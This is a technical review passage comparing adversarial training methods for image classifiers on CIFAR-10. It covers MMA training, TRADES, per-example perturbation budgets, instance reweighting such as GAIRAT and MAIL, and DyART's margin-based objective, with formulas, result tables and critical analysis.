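Ding and colleagues tested each network with the combined attacks at eight l-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. In the table, MMA-32 is the network trained with $d_{\max}=32/255$, and PGD-8 is a network trained in the standard way with a fixed budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that keeps a shared budget and penalizes changes in the network's predictions within it. The ensemble takes a majority vote among networks trained with different fixed budgets.

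| Network | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Mean over eight budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 20.0% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 23.2% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 9.8% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 19.2% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 21.6% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 22.5% |
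| Ensemble of PGD networks | 87.38% | 46.95% | 15.10% | 2.35% | 20.7% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 23.6% |

At 8/255, MMA-32 is ahead of PGD-8 by 0.71 percentage points, or 71 of the 10,000 test images. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so the two are nearly tied, and PGD-8 is 0.78 points better on clean images. MMA-32 has a clear lead at larger budgets, with 18.91% against 12.33% at 16/255. It achieves these results without being trained specifically for either budget.

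TRADES has about the same clean accuracy as MMA-32, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 5.74 points higher, far more than sampling error can explain.

### Choosing the threshold when the budget is unknown

Ding and colleagues recommend MMA training when the size of an attacker's perturbations is unknown. With standard adversarial training, raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, and training collapses at 24/255. They argue that MMA training is insensitive to $d_{\max}$ by comparison, and the CIFAR-10 results mostly support this. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and never leads to collapse.

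The hinge suggests why. MMA-32 classifies only 0.81% of test images correctly under attack at 32/255, so at least 99% of the test margins are below the threshold. Margins on training images are probably larger, but if few of them reach $d_{\max}$ either, raising it further can have little effect. For MMA-12, up to 24% of test margins exceed the threshold, so the threshold matters more. That network has the highest clean accuracy of the three and the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255. The method therefore seems insensitive to $d_{\max}$ only once the threshold is larger than most of the margins. In practice, setting it too high does little harm.

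Without MMA training, someone who doesn't know the budget could train several networks with different budgets and combine their predictions by voting. The ensemble in the table is 3 points more accurate than MMA-32 on clean images and about equal at 8/255, but less accurate at larger budgets. It also requires training and running several networks. An ensemble of networks trained with growing budgets reached a higher mean of 23.6% over the eight budgets, but its clean accuracy was only 76.73%.

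The mean over budgets is a natural score for MMA training because it is closely related to the average margin. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ equals the average margin, if misclassified images count as having zero margin. Applying the trapezoid rule to the clean accuracy and the eight robust accuracies gives an average margin of about 8.1/255 for PGD-8, 8.8/255 for PGD-16, 8.9/255 for MMA-32 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, since the attacks may miss adversarial examples.

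By this estimate, TRADES produces larger average margins on test images than MMA training, which is designed to maximize the average margin, even though TRADES never measures a margin and uses the same budget for every image. This weakens the case for MMA training as the best choice when the budget is unknown. Ding and colleagues point out that MMA-32 does better against larger perturbations. Its lead is less than 2 points at each budget from 16/255 upwards, while TRADES leads by up to 6 points at smaller budgets.

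The smaller budgets also matter more in practice, because larger perturbations are more likely to change what people see in a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this can happen even at 8/255. Ding and colleagues consider the ideas behind the two methods compatible and suggest combining them.

### What the objective leaves out

In MMA training, a misclassified image contributes only ordinary cross-entropy, and it gets a margin term once the network classifies it correctly. This change is smooth because a correctly classified image's boundary point approaches the image itself as its margin approaches zero. The network therefore trains on almost the same input, with the same total weight, just before and just after the change. By contrast, the signed distance of Elsayed and colleagues gives misclassified images a margin target as well.

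But misclassified images may be the ones that most need perturbing. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an experiment from the work on MART, another variant of adversarial training. The researchers trained a network with ten-step PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly, then set aside the 13% it got wrong and an equal number it got right. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during adversarial training drastically reduced the final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect.

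MMA training also leaves misclassified images unperturbed, so it may lose some robustness for the same reason. The loss is probably smaller than in the MART experiment, where the chosen images stayed unperturbed throughout. MMA training perturbs an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly, so only images that the network never classifies correctly stay unperturbed for the whole run.

The objective also depends on the average margin, which can increase while some margins shrink. Suppose half the images have margins of 4/255 and the other half 12/255. If an update changes these to 2/255 and 16/255, the average rises from 8/255 to 9/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stays at 50%, but at 3/255 it falls from 100% to 50%. The hinge objective still improves as long as $d_{\max}$ is at least 16/255, because it weights a given change in margin equally for vulnerable and safe images.

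Maximizing the smallest margin, as a support vector machine does, would rule out that update. But on a dataset like CIFAR-10, a single ambiguous or mislabelled picture could then determine the result. Xu and colleagues criticize MMA training for weighting all images equally, regardless of how vulnerable each one is. They observed margins shrinking in this way during standard adversarial training, but did not measure this in MMA training.

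## Other ways to give each example its own budget or weight

MMA training finds each image's budget by searching for the decision boundary. Several other methods set the budget from a signal that takes less computation, such as whether a single attack succeeded or how confident the network is. Others keep every budget at 8/255 and weight each image differently in the loss. The two approaches tend to treat vulnerable images in opposite ways, since budget methods usually give them smaller perturbations and weighting methods usually give them larger weights.

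### The case for and against a shared budget

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a shared budget can be impossible to meet. Within 8/255 of one CIFAR-10 training image of a bird, they found images that look like deer. A network that labels everything in that neighbourhood "bird" will misclassify similar deer at test time. Other images keep their class under much larger perturbations, so their budget could be larger than 8/255.

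Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, illustrate the harm of an overly large budget with a linear classifier on two classes separable with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a budget of 4, no line can classify every perturbed point correctly, so training fits only some of them and places the boundary badly. Large budgets can do harm even when the network fits its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. Under attack at 0.01, both versions classified over 99% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy was 69.8% with the smaller training budget and 66.0% with the larger.

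It isn't clear how many images have this problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) that the classes in benchmark image datasets are separated. This is compatible with the bird example, because the deer-like images near the bird are not in the training set. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label, which suggests that the problem is real but affects a minority of images.

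The main argument for a shared budget is that the attacker has the same budget for every image at test time. If that budget is 8/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 counts as a failure, even if the image is ambiguous and a margin of that size is sensible.

On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared their method, which gives each example its own perturbation budget, with standard adversarial training at 16/255. With a 50-layer residual network, individual budgets raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 49.1% to 54.6%, but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. They measured robust accuracy with 1,000-step PGD that targeted a random wrong class.

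### Budgets that follow the attack

Balaji and colleagues store a budget $\epsilon_i$ for every training image and update it once per epoch. The algorithm first runs PGD with a slightly larger budget, $\epsilon_i+\gamma$. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger budget becomes the proposal. Otherwise the algorithm tries $\epsilon_i$ again, and proposes $\epsilon_i-\gamma$ if that attack succeeds too. The stored value then moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the proposal:

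$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\epsilon_i+\beta\,\epsilon_i^{\text{proposed}}.$$

For example, with $\gamma=1/255$ and $\beta=0.1$, if an image with a budget of 6/255 resists an attack at 7/255, its budget rises to 6.1/255. Over many epochs the budget settles near the distance at which PGD starts to succeed, which MMA training also searches for. Each budget update needs one or two PGD runs, and making the training example needs another. Misclassified images stay unperturbed, as in MMA training.

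An untrained network's predictions are random, so nearly every attack succeeds and the budgets would shrink rapidly. Balaji and colleagues therefore give every example the same budget for about the first ten epochs. On an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), skipping this warm-up raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.2% to 38.1%.

A smaller shared budget would also improve clean accuracy, so a fair comparison has to include one. Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at shared budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean against robust accuracy. Their networks with per-example budgets did better than the resulting trade-off curve. The images that ended up with small budgets were often ones that people would also find ambiguous.

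Customized adversarial training (CAT), from Cheng and colleagues, starts each image's budget $\epsilon_i$ at zero. Each time the image comes up in training, the algorithm attacks it with a budget of $\epsilon_i+\eta$. If the attack fails, $\epsilon_i$ rises by $\eta$, up to a cap; otherwise it stays the same. The same attack supplies the training example, so updating the budget adds almost no computation. But the budget can never fall, even if later training brings the decision boundary closer to the image.

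CAT also softens the label as the budget grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\epsilon_i\,u,$$

where $y_i$ puts all the probability on the true class, $u$ is a random distribution over the classes and $c$ is a constant. When $c\,\epsilon_i=0.3$, the target for the true class is 0.7 plus a random share of the other 0.3. Cheng and colleagues reason that a perfect two-class model should give each class a probability of one half at the boundary, so a target of 100% there distorts it. They found that adapting the budget without softening the labels did not work well.

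Cheng and colleagues report that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 93.48% clean accuracy and, for perturbations of size 8/255, 73% accuracy under PGD and 71% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The best earlier network they list reached 58.6% and 56.8% under these attacks. The new scores are hard to believe, since they come close to the top RobustBench entry of April 2026, which faced the stronger AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that networks trained with softened labels tend to resist PGD better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can be a sign of gradient masking. To counter this gap, they offer a version of the loss with an added logit-difference term.

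### A radius set by a calibration network

A successful attack may barely cross the boundary or end up deep inside another class. *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (Yang and Xu, 2022) uses a second classifier, the calibration network, to tell these cases apart. It trains only on clean images, so its boundary should show where the classes lie without adversarial training. However, the calibration network is not fully independent of adversarial training, because it takes its input features from the adversarially trained network.

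Let $s_i$ be the calibration network's highest class probability at the perturbed image minus its probability for the true class, with both probabilities slightly smoothed. The budget for the next epoch is

$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow\min\left(\epsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\epsilon_i\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual shared budget and $\rho$ is the overshoot that the method tolerates. With $\rho=0.2$ and $s_i=0.4$, a budget of 8/255 halves to 4/255. If $s_i$ is then 0.1, the budget doubles again. If the calibration network still prefers the true class, $s_i$ is zero and the budget returns to its cap. Yang and Xu start with $\rho=0.05$ and raise it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90, so training moves from mild to stronger perturbations.

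On ResNet-18, the method improved clean accuracy by 3.65 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.66 points over standard adversarial training. The evidence for better robustness is weak. Under 20-step PGD, one table lists 48.89% accuracy for the new method and 47.83% for standard adversarial training, but a figure in the same paper lists 49.03% for standard adversarial training.

Because of the cap, this method can only shrink budgets. When Yang and Xu raised the cap to $1.25\,\epsilon$, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose to 51.72% and clean accuracy fell to 86.93%, which was still above the 84.66% from standard training.

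Yang and Xu also analyse two Gaussian classes and conclude that l2 adversarial training makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between the class means, however the classes are spread. Yan and colleagues derived the same boundary for a linear penalty on distance. But Yang and Xu's formula does not include the budget, so the formula can't hold for very small budgets. With a budget of zero, their objective is ordinary maximum likelihood, which recovers the true spread and the best boundary.

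### Budgets from the network's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, compute the budget directly from the network's output on the clean image:

$$\epsilon_i=e^{\alpha m_i}\cdot\frac{8}{255}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes, so it lies between $-1$ and 1. With $\alpha=0.58$, the setting used for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the budget is about 4.5/255 for an image that the network confidently misclassifies, 8/255 for a tie between the two probabilities, and 14.3/255 for an image that it classifies correctly with certainty. Because large budgets make early training difficult, the first 80 of the 110 epochs use a budget of 4/255 for every image.

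The reasoning is that safe images need longer perturbations to be useful in training. With two classes, lowering the logit difference from 0 to $-1$ raises cross-entropy by 0.62, while lowering it from 3 to 2 raises it by only 0.08. Fakorede and colleagues state a theorem that, under the same budget, the loss always increases more for an image with a higher clean loss. This is true for a linear classifier with two classes, but in a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so the theorem can only describe a tendency.

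A variant replaces $m_i$ with the root-mean-square difference between the true class's probability and the probabilities of all classes. It never lowers a budget below 8/255, and it gives a confidently misclassified image a larger budget (about 9.7/255) than an image for which the model finds every class equally likely (8/255). This conflicts with the aim of giving vulnerable images smaller budgets. Yet its AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 are within 0.1 points of the original rule's when each is applied to standard adversarial training. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from larger budgets for safe images, which is consistent with the effect of Yang and Xu's higher cap.

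The table compares each method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Each cell gives the score with a shared budget, then with individual budgets.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.20% → 87.26% | 42.36% → 41.16% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Balaji and colleagues | Wide residual network | 86.85% → 91.34% | 44.84% → 46.54% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
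| Yang and Xu | ResNet-18 | 84.66% → 88.31% | 43.66% → 44.32% | AutoAttack |
| Fakorede and colleagues, original rule | ResNet-18 | 84.10% → 83.78% | 47.95% → 49.96% | AutoAttack |
| Fakorede and colleagues, original rule | Wide residual network | 86.21% → 86.82% | 51.92% → 54.16% | AutoAttack |

Methods that mostly shrink budgets improve clean accuracy, and the one method that enlarges many budgets improves robust accuracy. The robustness gains are small compared with the effects of other differences in training. For ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, the two baselines that use the same budget for every example differ by 4.3 points, which is more than either method gains.

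Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the effect of changing only a few examples' budgets. They used single-step adversarial training, which is much faster than PGD training but prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to stronger attacks. They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by confidence, divided it into 32 groups and changed one group's budget at a time. Cutting the least confident group's budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 0.47 points. Raising the budget for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting.

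Using smaller training budgets for 3% of the images slightly improved robustness at the full budget, which is some evidence against the argument for matching the training budget to the attacker's. This result seems to conflict with the MART experiment, where robustness dropped drastically, but that experiment left 13% of the images unperturbed and used ten-step PGD.

Zhao and colleagues' own method changes the budget for about eight images at each end of the confidence ranking, down to 4/255 for the least confident and up to 12/255 for the most confident. The rest stay at 8/255. The network reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.41% for TDAT, an earlier single-step method. The gain can't be attributed to the budget rule alone, because the method also adjusts the labels and adds a smoothness penalty.

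### Weighting by the number of attack steps

Weighting methods leave the budget unchanged and multiply each image's loss by a weight. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) draws the same distinction in its work on fairness between classes, where weights control how strongly training optimizes a class and budgets control how difficult its examples are.

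GAIRAT, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives more weight to training images that are easy to attack. They argue that networks have too little capacity to fit all adversarial examples, so the examples should be weighted. Networks large enough to fit every clean training image still made errors on adversarial ones after 100 epochs. As training goes on, most images become hard to attack, and together they can dominate the loss even though the few vulnerable ones matter more for the decision boundary.

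GAIRAT measures vulnerability by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps the image withstands before the network misclassifies it. An image that the network already gets wrong has $\kappa=0$. If PGD takes $K$ steps in total, the weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

which the algorithm then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, the weight before this division is 0.98 for three steps, 0.5 for five, 0.02 for seven and 0.00005 for ten. The constant $\lambda$ shifts the curve, and a very large value restores equal weights. In the ResNet-18 experiments, weighting starts only after 30 epochs, because the counts mean little before the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

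On a wide residual network, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. Under PGD with five restarts, the same network's accuracy fell by 5.3 points between the best and last checkpoints with GAIRAT, and by 5.2 points with standard adversarial training. These results give little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the weights reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training. They acknowledge that the method does not defend equally well against all attacks.

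### Replacing step counts with probabilities

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that step counts are coarse and depend on the path the attack takes. A ten-step attack gives only eleven possible counts. An image whose predicted label changes on the tenth step gets the same count as one whose label never changes, so both get the smallest weight.

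To show that the step count depends on the attack's path, they attacked one image with 50 steps of PGD. The loss stopped rising at about step 14 and the attack never succeeded, so the image got the maximum count of 50 and looked safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size made the network misclassify the same image at step 15.

In the ResNet-18 experiments with GAIRAT, each step is 2/255 and the budget is 8/255, so four steps in one direction reach the edge of the permitted region. Further steps can change the direction of the perturbation but can't make it longer. Step counts above four therefore reflect the difficulty of PGD's search more than the distance to the boundary.

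Wang and colleagues' method, MAIL, uses the probability margin $PM$ instead, which is the true class's probability minus the largest other probability. This is the quantity that Fakorede and colleagues later used for budgets. MAIL can compute it on the clean image or the perturbed one, and Wang and colleagues chose the perturbed one after it did slightly better. The weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(PM-\beta)}},$$

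again rescaled within the batch. GAIRAT's tanh formula describes the same S-shaped curve, so the main difference is the measure of vulnerability that goes into it.

MAIL's weights depend heavily on its settings. When MAIL modifies standard adversarial training, it uses $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$. A perturbed image with $PM=-0.9$ then has a weight of 0.98, while one on the boundary has a weight of 0.007. Most of the weight therefore goes to images that the attack has pushed far into the wrong class. The version based on TRADES uses $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, which gives the same two images weights of 0.86 and 0.5.

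The probability margin is continuous, and it depends on the attack's end point but not on the steps taken to reach it. A stronger attack can find a different end point, so the margin computed on perturbed images still depends on the attack. The probability margin is also not a distance in input space, and like the logit margin, it can grow without the decision boundary moving.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255.

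| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% |
| MAIL with standard adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% |

GAIRAT gains 5.9 points under PGD but loses 11.8 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and AutoAttack lowers its score further. Wang and colleagues blame the unreliable step counts and suspect gradient masking. MAIL with standard adversarial training doesn't use step counts but shows a milder version of the same pattern, so they can't be the whole explanation. With TRADES and its gentler weights, MAIL gains under both attacks, but the gain under Carlini-Wagner is only 0.6 points and clean accuracy falls by 2.2.

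### Selecting examples and reversing the weights

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only a sample of each batch, chosen by vulnerability, mainly to save computation. It selects images with probability proportional to $1/(|\phi|+\epsilon_0)$, where $\phi$ is the logit margin and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Three images with logit margins of 0.5, 2 and $-4$ would have selection probabilities of about 73%, 18% and 9% for a single draw. The absolute value makes a confidently misclassified image unlikely to be chosen, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL would give it one of the largest weights.

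*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) lowers an example's weight as the example gets harder. The weight is $e^{-\beta f}$, where $f$ is the loss on the perturbed image. The underlying theory also includes a factor that would compensate for this on vulnerable images, but it is intractable to compute. Without that factor, a large $\beta$ would push the weights of hard examples almost to zero and leave only the easiest ones to train on. The method therefore uses a value such as $\beta=0.001$, at which a difference of 5 in the loss changes the weight by only 0.5%, so in practice it weights all images almost equally.

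## Giving priority to the smallest margins

GAIRAT weights images by the number of attack steps and MAIL by output probabilities, both of which only loosely track the margin. MMA training estimates the margin but gives the same weight to every correctly classified image whose margin is below a threshold. Xu and colleagues make the weight depend on the margin itself, because they found that a single update in standard adversarial training can move the boundary away from some vulnerable images and towards others.

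### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights $\theta(t)$ follow a smooth path. Write $R_i(t)$ for the margin of image $i$ at time $t$. The speed of the boundary relative to that image is the time derivative of its margin, and the chain rule expresses it through the margin's gradient:

$$s_i=\frac{dR_i}{dt}=\nabla_\theta R_i\cdot\theta'(t)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x_i,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x_i,\theta)\|_q}.$$

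Here $\phi$ is the logit margin and $\hat x_i$ is the nearest boundary point. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image. To find the speed under a given training method, we substitute that method's direction of change for $\theta'$. For gradient descent, this is the negative gradient of the loss. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the margin by about $\eta s_i$, so we can estimate the change without a second boundary search after the update.

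In the earlier one-dimensional classifier, $\phi(x)=2x-2$, the boundary is at 1 and an input at 3 has margin 2. The derivatives of this margin with respect to the slope and the intercept are both 0.5. If training changes the slope at a rate of $-0.1$ and the intercept at a rate of 0.3, the boundary's speed relative to the input at 3 is $0.5\times(-0.1)+0.5\times0.3=0.1$. An input of the other class at 0 has margin 1. The boundary is moving left, toward this input, so its speed relative to it is $-0.1$.

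In one dimension, this conflict is unavoidable, since a boundary between two points can only move away from one by approaching the other. More generally, the margins of two correctly classified images from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise some point would lie within both margins and need both labels. Two margins below 8/255 add up to less than 16/255, so this limit can only cause a conflict between images less than 16/255 apart. If the classes in benchmark datasets are as well separated as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues believe, such pairs are rare. Most conflicts between vulnerable images must then have another cause, probably that the network classifies all images with the same weights.

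### Conflicting dynamics

Xu and colleagues visualized these speeds under adversarial training and found that the boundary moves away from some vulnerable images but closer to others, which they call conflicting dynamics. *Everyone Matters* describes the same framework and behaviour in nearly the same words, with "robust radii" in place of "margins", so it looks like an earlier version of the work rather than an independent confirmation.

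The speeds are reliable only where the search finds the true nearest boundary point. A negative speed also doesn't mean the image will finish training with a smaller margin, since a margin that shrinks in one step may grow by more in the next. Adversarial training greatly increases robust accuracy over a full run. The finding suggests that losses on some images partly offset gains on others, but it doesn't show how large those losses are over the whole of training.

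A vulnerable image can lose margin in such a step for two reasons. Other images in the batch may move the weights in a way that brings the boundary closer to it. The image's own loss can also reduce its margin, because standard training perturbs an image with a margin of 4/255 by up to 8/255, well past the boundary. Ding and colleagues showed that lowering the loss there is guaranteed only to raise an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may fall. The speed is negative in both cases, so its sign doesn't distinguish between them.

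### Why a convex cost favours small margins

Xu and colleagues' method is called Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It minimizes a cost $h(R_i)$ on each margin, where $h$ is decreasing and convex. We can see what these two properties do by following gradient descent on the total cost. The weights move in the direction

$$\theta'=-\sum_j\nabla_\theta h(R_j)=\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\theta R_j,\qquad w_j=-h'(R_j),$$

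and the speed relative to image $i$ is

$$s_i=w_i\,\|\nabla_\theta R_i\|_2^2+\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\nabla_\theta R_i\cdot\nabla_\theta R_j.$$

Because $h$ is decreasing, every weight $w_j$ is positive, so an image's own term never reduces its margin. Because $h$ is convex, its slope gets flatter as the margin grows, so images with smaller margins get larger weights. The remaining terms are negative whenever two images need the network's parameters to move in opposing directions, and the outcome then depends on the ratio of the two images' weights.

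Suppose a network has two parameters and two training images. The image with the smaller margin has margin gradient $(1,0)$, and the other has $(-2,1)$. With equal weights, the parameters move in the direction $(-1,1)$, so the smaller margin shrinks at a rate of 1 and the larger grows at a rate of 3. If the first image has 2.25 times the weight of the second, the direction is $(0.25,1)$ and both margins grow, the smaller at a rate of 0.25 and the larger at 0.5. If it has three times the weight, the smaller margin grows at a rate of 1 and the larger shrinks at the same rate.

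Both margins grow only when the ratio is between 2 and 2.5. Below that range the vulnerable image loses margin, and above it the safer image does. Convexity therefore can't remove conflicts between images, but it can shift the losses to images with larger margins.

### How strong the preference is

DyART's cost is

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R}, & R<r_0,\\[4pt] 0, & R\ge r_0.\end{cases}$$

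An image whose margin $R$ is below the threshold $r_0$ therefore has weight $e^{-\alpha R}$, and all other images have zero weight. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the preference for small margins. According to *Does simple trump complex?*, which reused DyART's settings, Xu and colleagues used $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$.

The effect of these settings depends on the unit of $R$. The formula compares $R$ with 16/255, which implies that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an image with a margin of 4/255 has a weight of $e^{-0.047}=0.954$ and one with a margin of 12/255 has a weight of $e^{-0.141}=0.868$, so the first counts only 10% more than the second. Even an image on the decision boundary counts only 21% more than one just below the 16/255 threshold.

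The preference would be much stronger if the released code rescaled the margin before taking the exponential. This table gives the weights for $\alpha=3$ under three possible units.

| Unit of $R$ in the exponent | Margin 1/255 | Margin 4/255 | Margin 8/255 | Margin 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pixel range (0 to 1) | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.868 |
| Multiples of 8/255 | 0.687 | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
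| Multiples of 1/255 | 0.050 | 0.000006 | less than $10^{-10}$ | less than $10^{-15}$ |

If margins were measured in multiples of 1/255, almost no images would affect the cost function except those nearly touching the decision boundary, which can't be the intention. Multiples of 8/255 would give a sensible preference for small margins, but the published formula and threshold make sense only if margins are measured as fractions of the full pixel range.

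On that scale the cost is almost a straight line. It falls by 0.057 between a margin of zero and the threshold, while a line with slope $-1$ would fall by 0.063. Below the threshold, DyART's cost is therefore close to the linear hinge of MMA training and has the same weakness. The update we considered earlier changes two margins from 4/255 and 12/255 to 2/255 and 16/255, which raises the average but shrinks the margin of the more vulnerable image. If the larger margin stops just short of the threshold, the total cost falls from 0.607 to 0.602, so DyART would also accept this update. It would reject the update only if $\alpha$ were above about 16.

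An experiment in *Does simple trump complex?* fits this reading. Replacing the linear hinge in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues with the exponential cost improved accuracy under a PGD variant only when the weight of the whole margin term also increased, from 25 to 1,000. AutoAttack accuracy stayed near zero either way.

The threshold is probably the more effective way of setting priorities. It limits the margin term to images with margins below 16/255, whereas without it an image with a margin of 20/255 would still have a weight of 0.79. The threshold is twice the usual test budget, which leaves some room for margins to be smaller on test images than on training images. An image's margin loss drops from 0.276 to zero at the threshold, but this drop doesn't affect the gradient, so it doesn't help training move images past the threshold.

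### The soft margin

FAB linearizes the boundary with every rival class, which requires the gradients of all $K$ logits at each iteration. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues replace the maximum over rivals in the logit margin with a smooth function:

$$\phi_\beta(x)=f_y(x)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta f_j(x)}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the soft logit margin from MMA training. A larger $\beta$ makes the largest rival logit dominate the sum, and the error shrinks in proportion:

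$$\phi(x)-\frac{\log(K-1)}{\beta}\ \le\ \phi_\beta(x)\ \le\ \phi(x).$$

DyART uses $\beta=5$. With ten classes, the gap is at most 0.44, compared with 2.2 for MMA training, and it is usually much smaller. If two rival classes are tied and the rest are far behind, the gap is 0.14. If one of the two trails the other by 1, the gap is only 0.001.

The soft margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point where $\phi_\beta=0$. It can't exceed the true margin if $\phi_\beta$ is positive at the image. At the nearest point on the true boundary, $\phi=0$, so $\phi_\beta$ is zero or negative. $\phi_\beta$ must therefore reach zero somewhere on the straight line from the image to that point, no farther away than the true boundary. If the soft logit margin falls by 50 per unit of l-infinity distance near the boundary, a gap of 0.14 between $\phi$ and $\phi_\beta$ shortens the distance by about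 0.003, or 0.7/255.

As with AN-PGD, the search may overestimate the distance to the soft boundary, so the distances used in training are not certified margins.

The search takes less computation because $\phi_\beta$ has a single gradient, which is the true class's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, with weights given by a softmax of $\beta f_j$. For example, two of these classes with logits 2.5 and 2.0 get 92% and 8% of the weight when the remaining logits are much lower. FAB can then treat the soft boundary like the boundary of a two-class problem, with one backward pass per iteration instead of ten on CIFAR-10 or a hundred on CIFAR-100.

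A larger $\beta$ brings the soft boundary closer to the real one, but rivals other than the current leader then have less influence on the search, and its gradient changes more abruptly when the leader changes. A smaller $\beta$ gives smoother gradients but a looser bound.

### The algorithm

DyART begins with ordinary training on clean images, called burn-in. The margin cost applies only to images that the network classifies correctly, and an untrained network misclassifies most images. In the replication reported in *Does simple trump complex?*, burn-in lasted 25 epochs and the DyART phase lasted 200.

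After burn-in, each update starts by running the network on a batch and finding the correctly classified images. For each of these images, FAB searches for the nearest point $\hat x_i$ on the image's soft boundary, and $R_i$ is the l-infinity distance from the image to that point. The margin term then excludes images with $R_i\ge r_0$.

The weight update lowers the sum of ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the whole batch of $N$ images, and the margin cost, averaged over the $m$ correctly classified images in the set $B^+$:

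$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i\in B^+}h(R_i).$$

Xu and colleagues set $\lambda=1{,}000$. A weight this large is reasonable because the margins are hundredths of a unit, so even a useful change in them hardly alters $h$. If every margin in the batch grew from 4/255 to 8/255, the average of $h$ would fall by 0.015 and the weighted term by about 15.

To differentiate the margin cost, DyART uses the margin's gradient at the soft boundary point. For an image below the threshold, the gradient of its cost is

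$$\nabla_\theta h(R_i)=-\frac{e^{-\alpha R_i}}{\|\nabla_x\phi_\beta(\hat x_i)\|_1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\phi_\beta(\hat x_i).$$

The fraction is a fixed number once the search has finished. The update therefore raises the soft logit margin at each boundary point by an amount proportional to that number, with no need to differentiate through the search.

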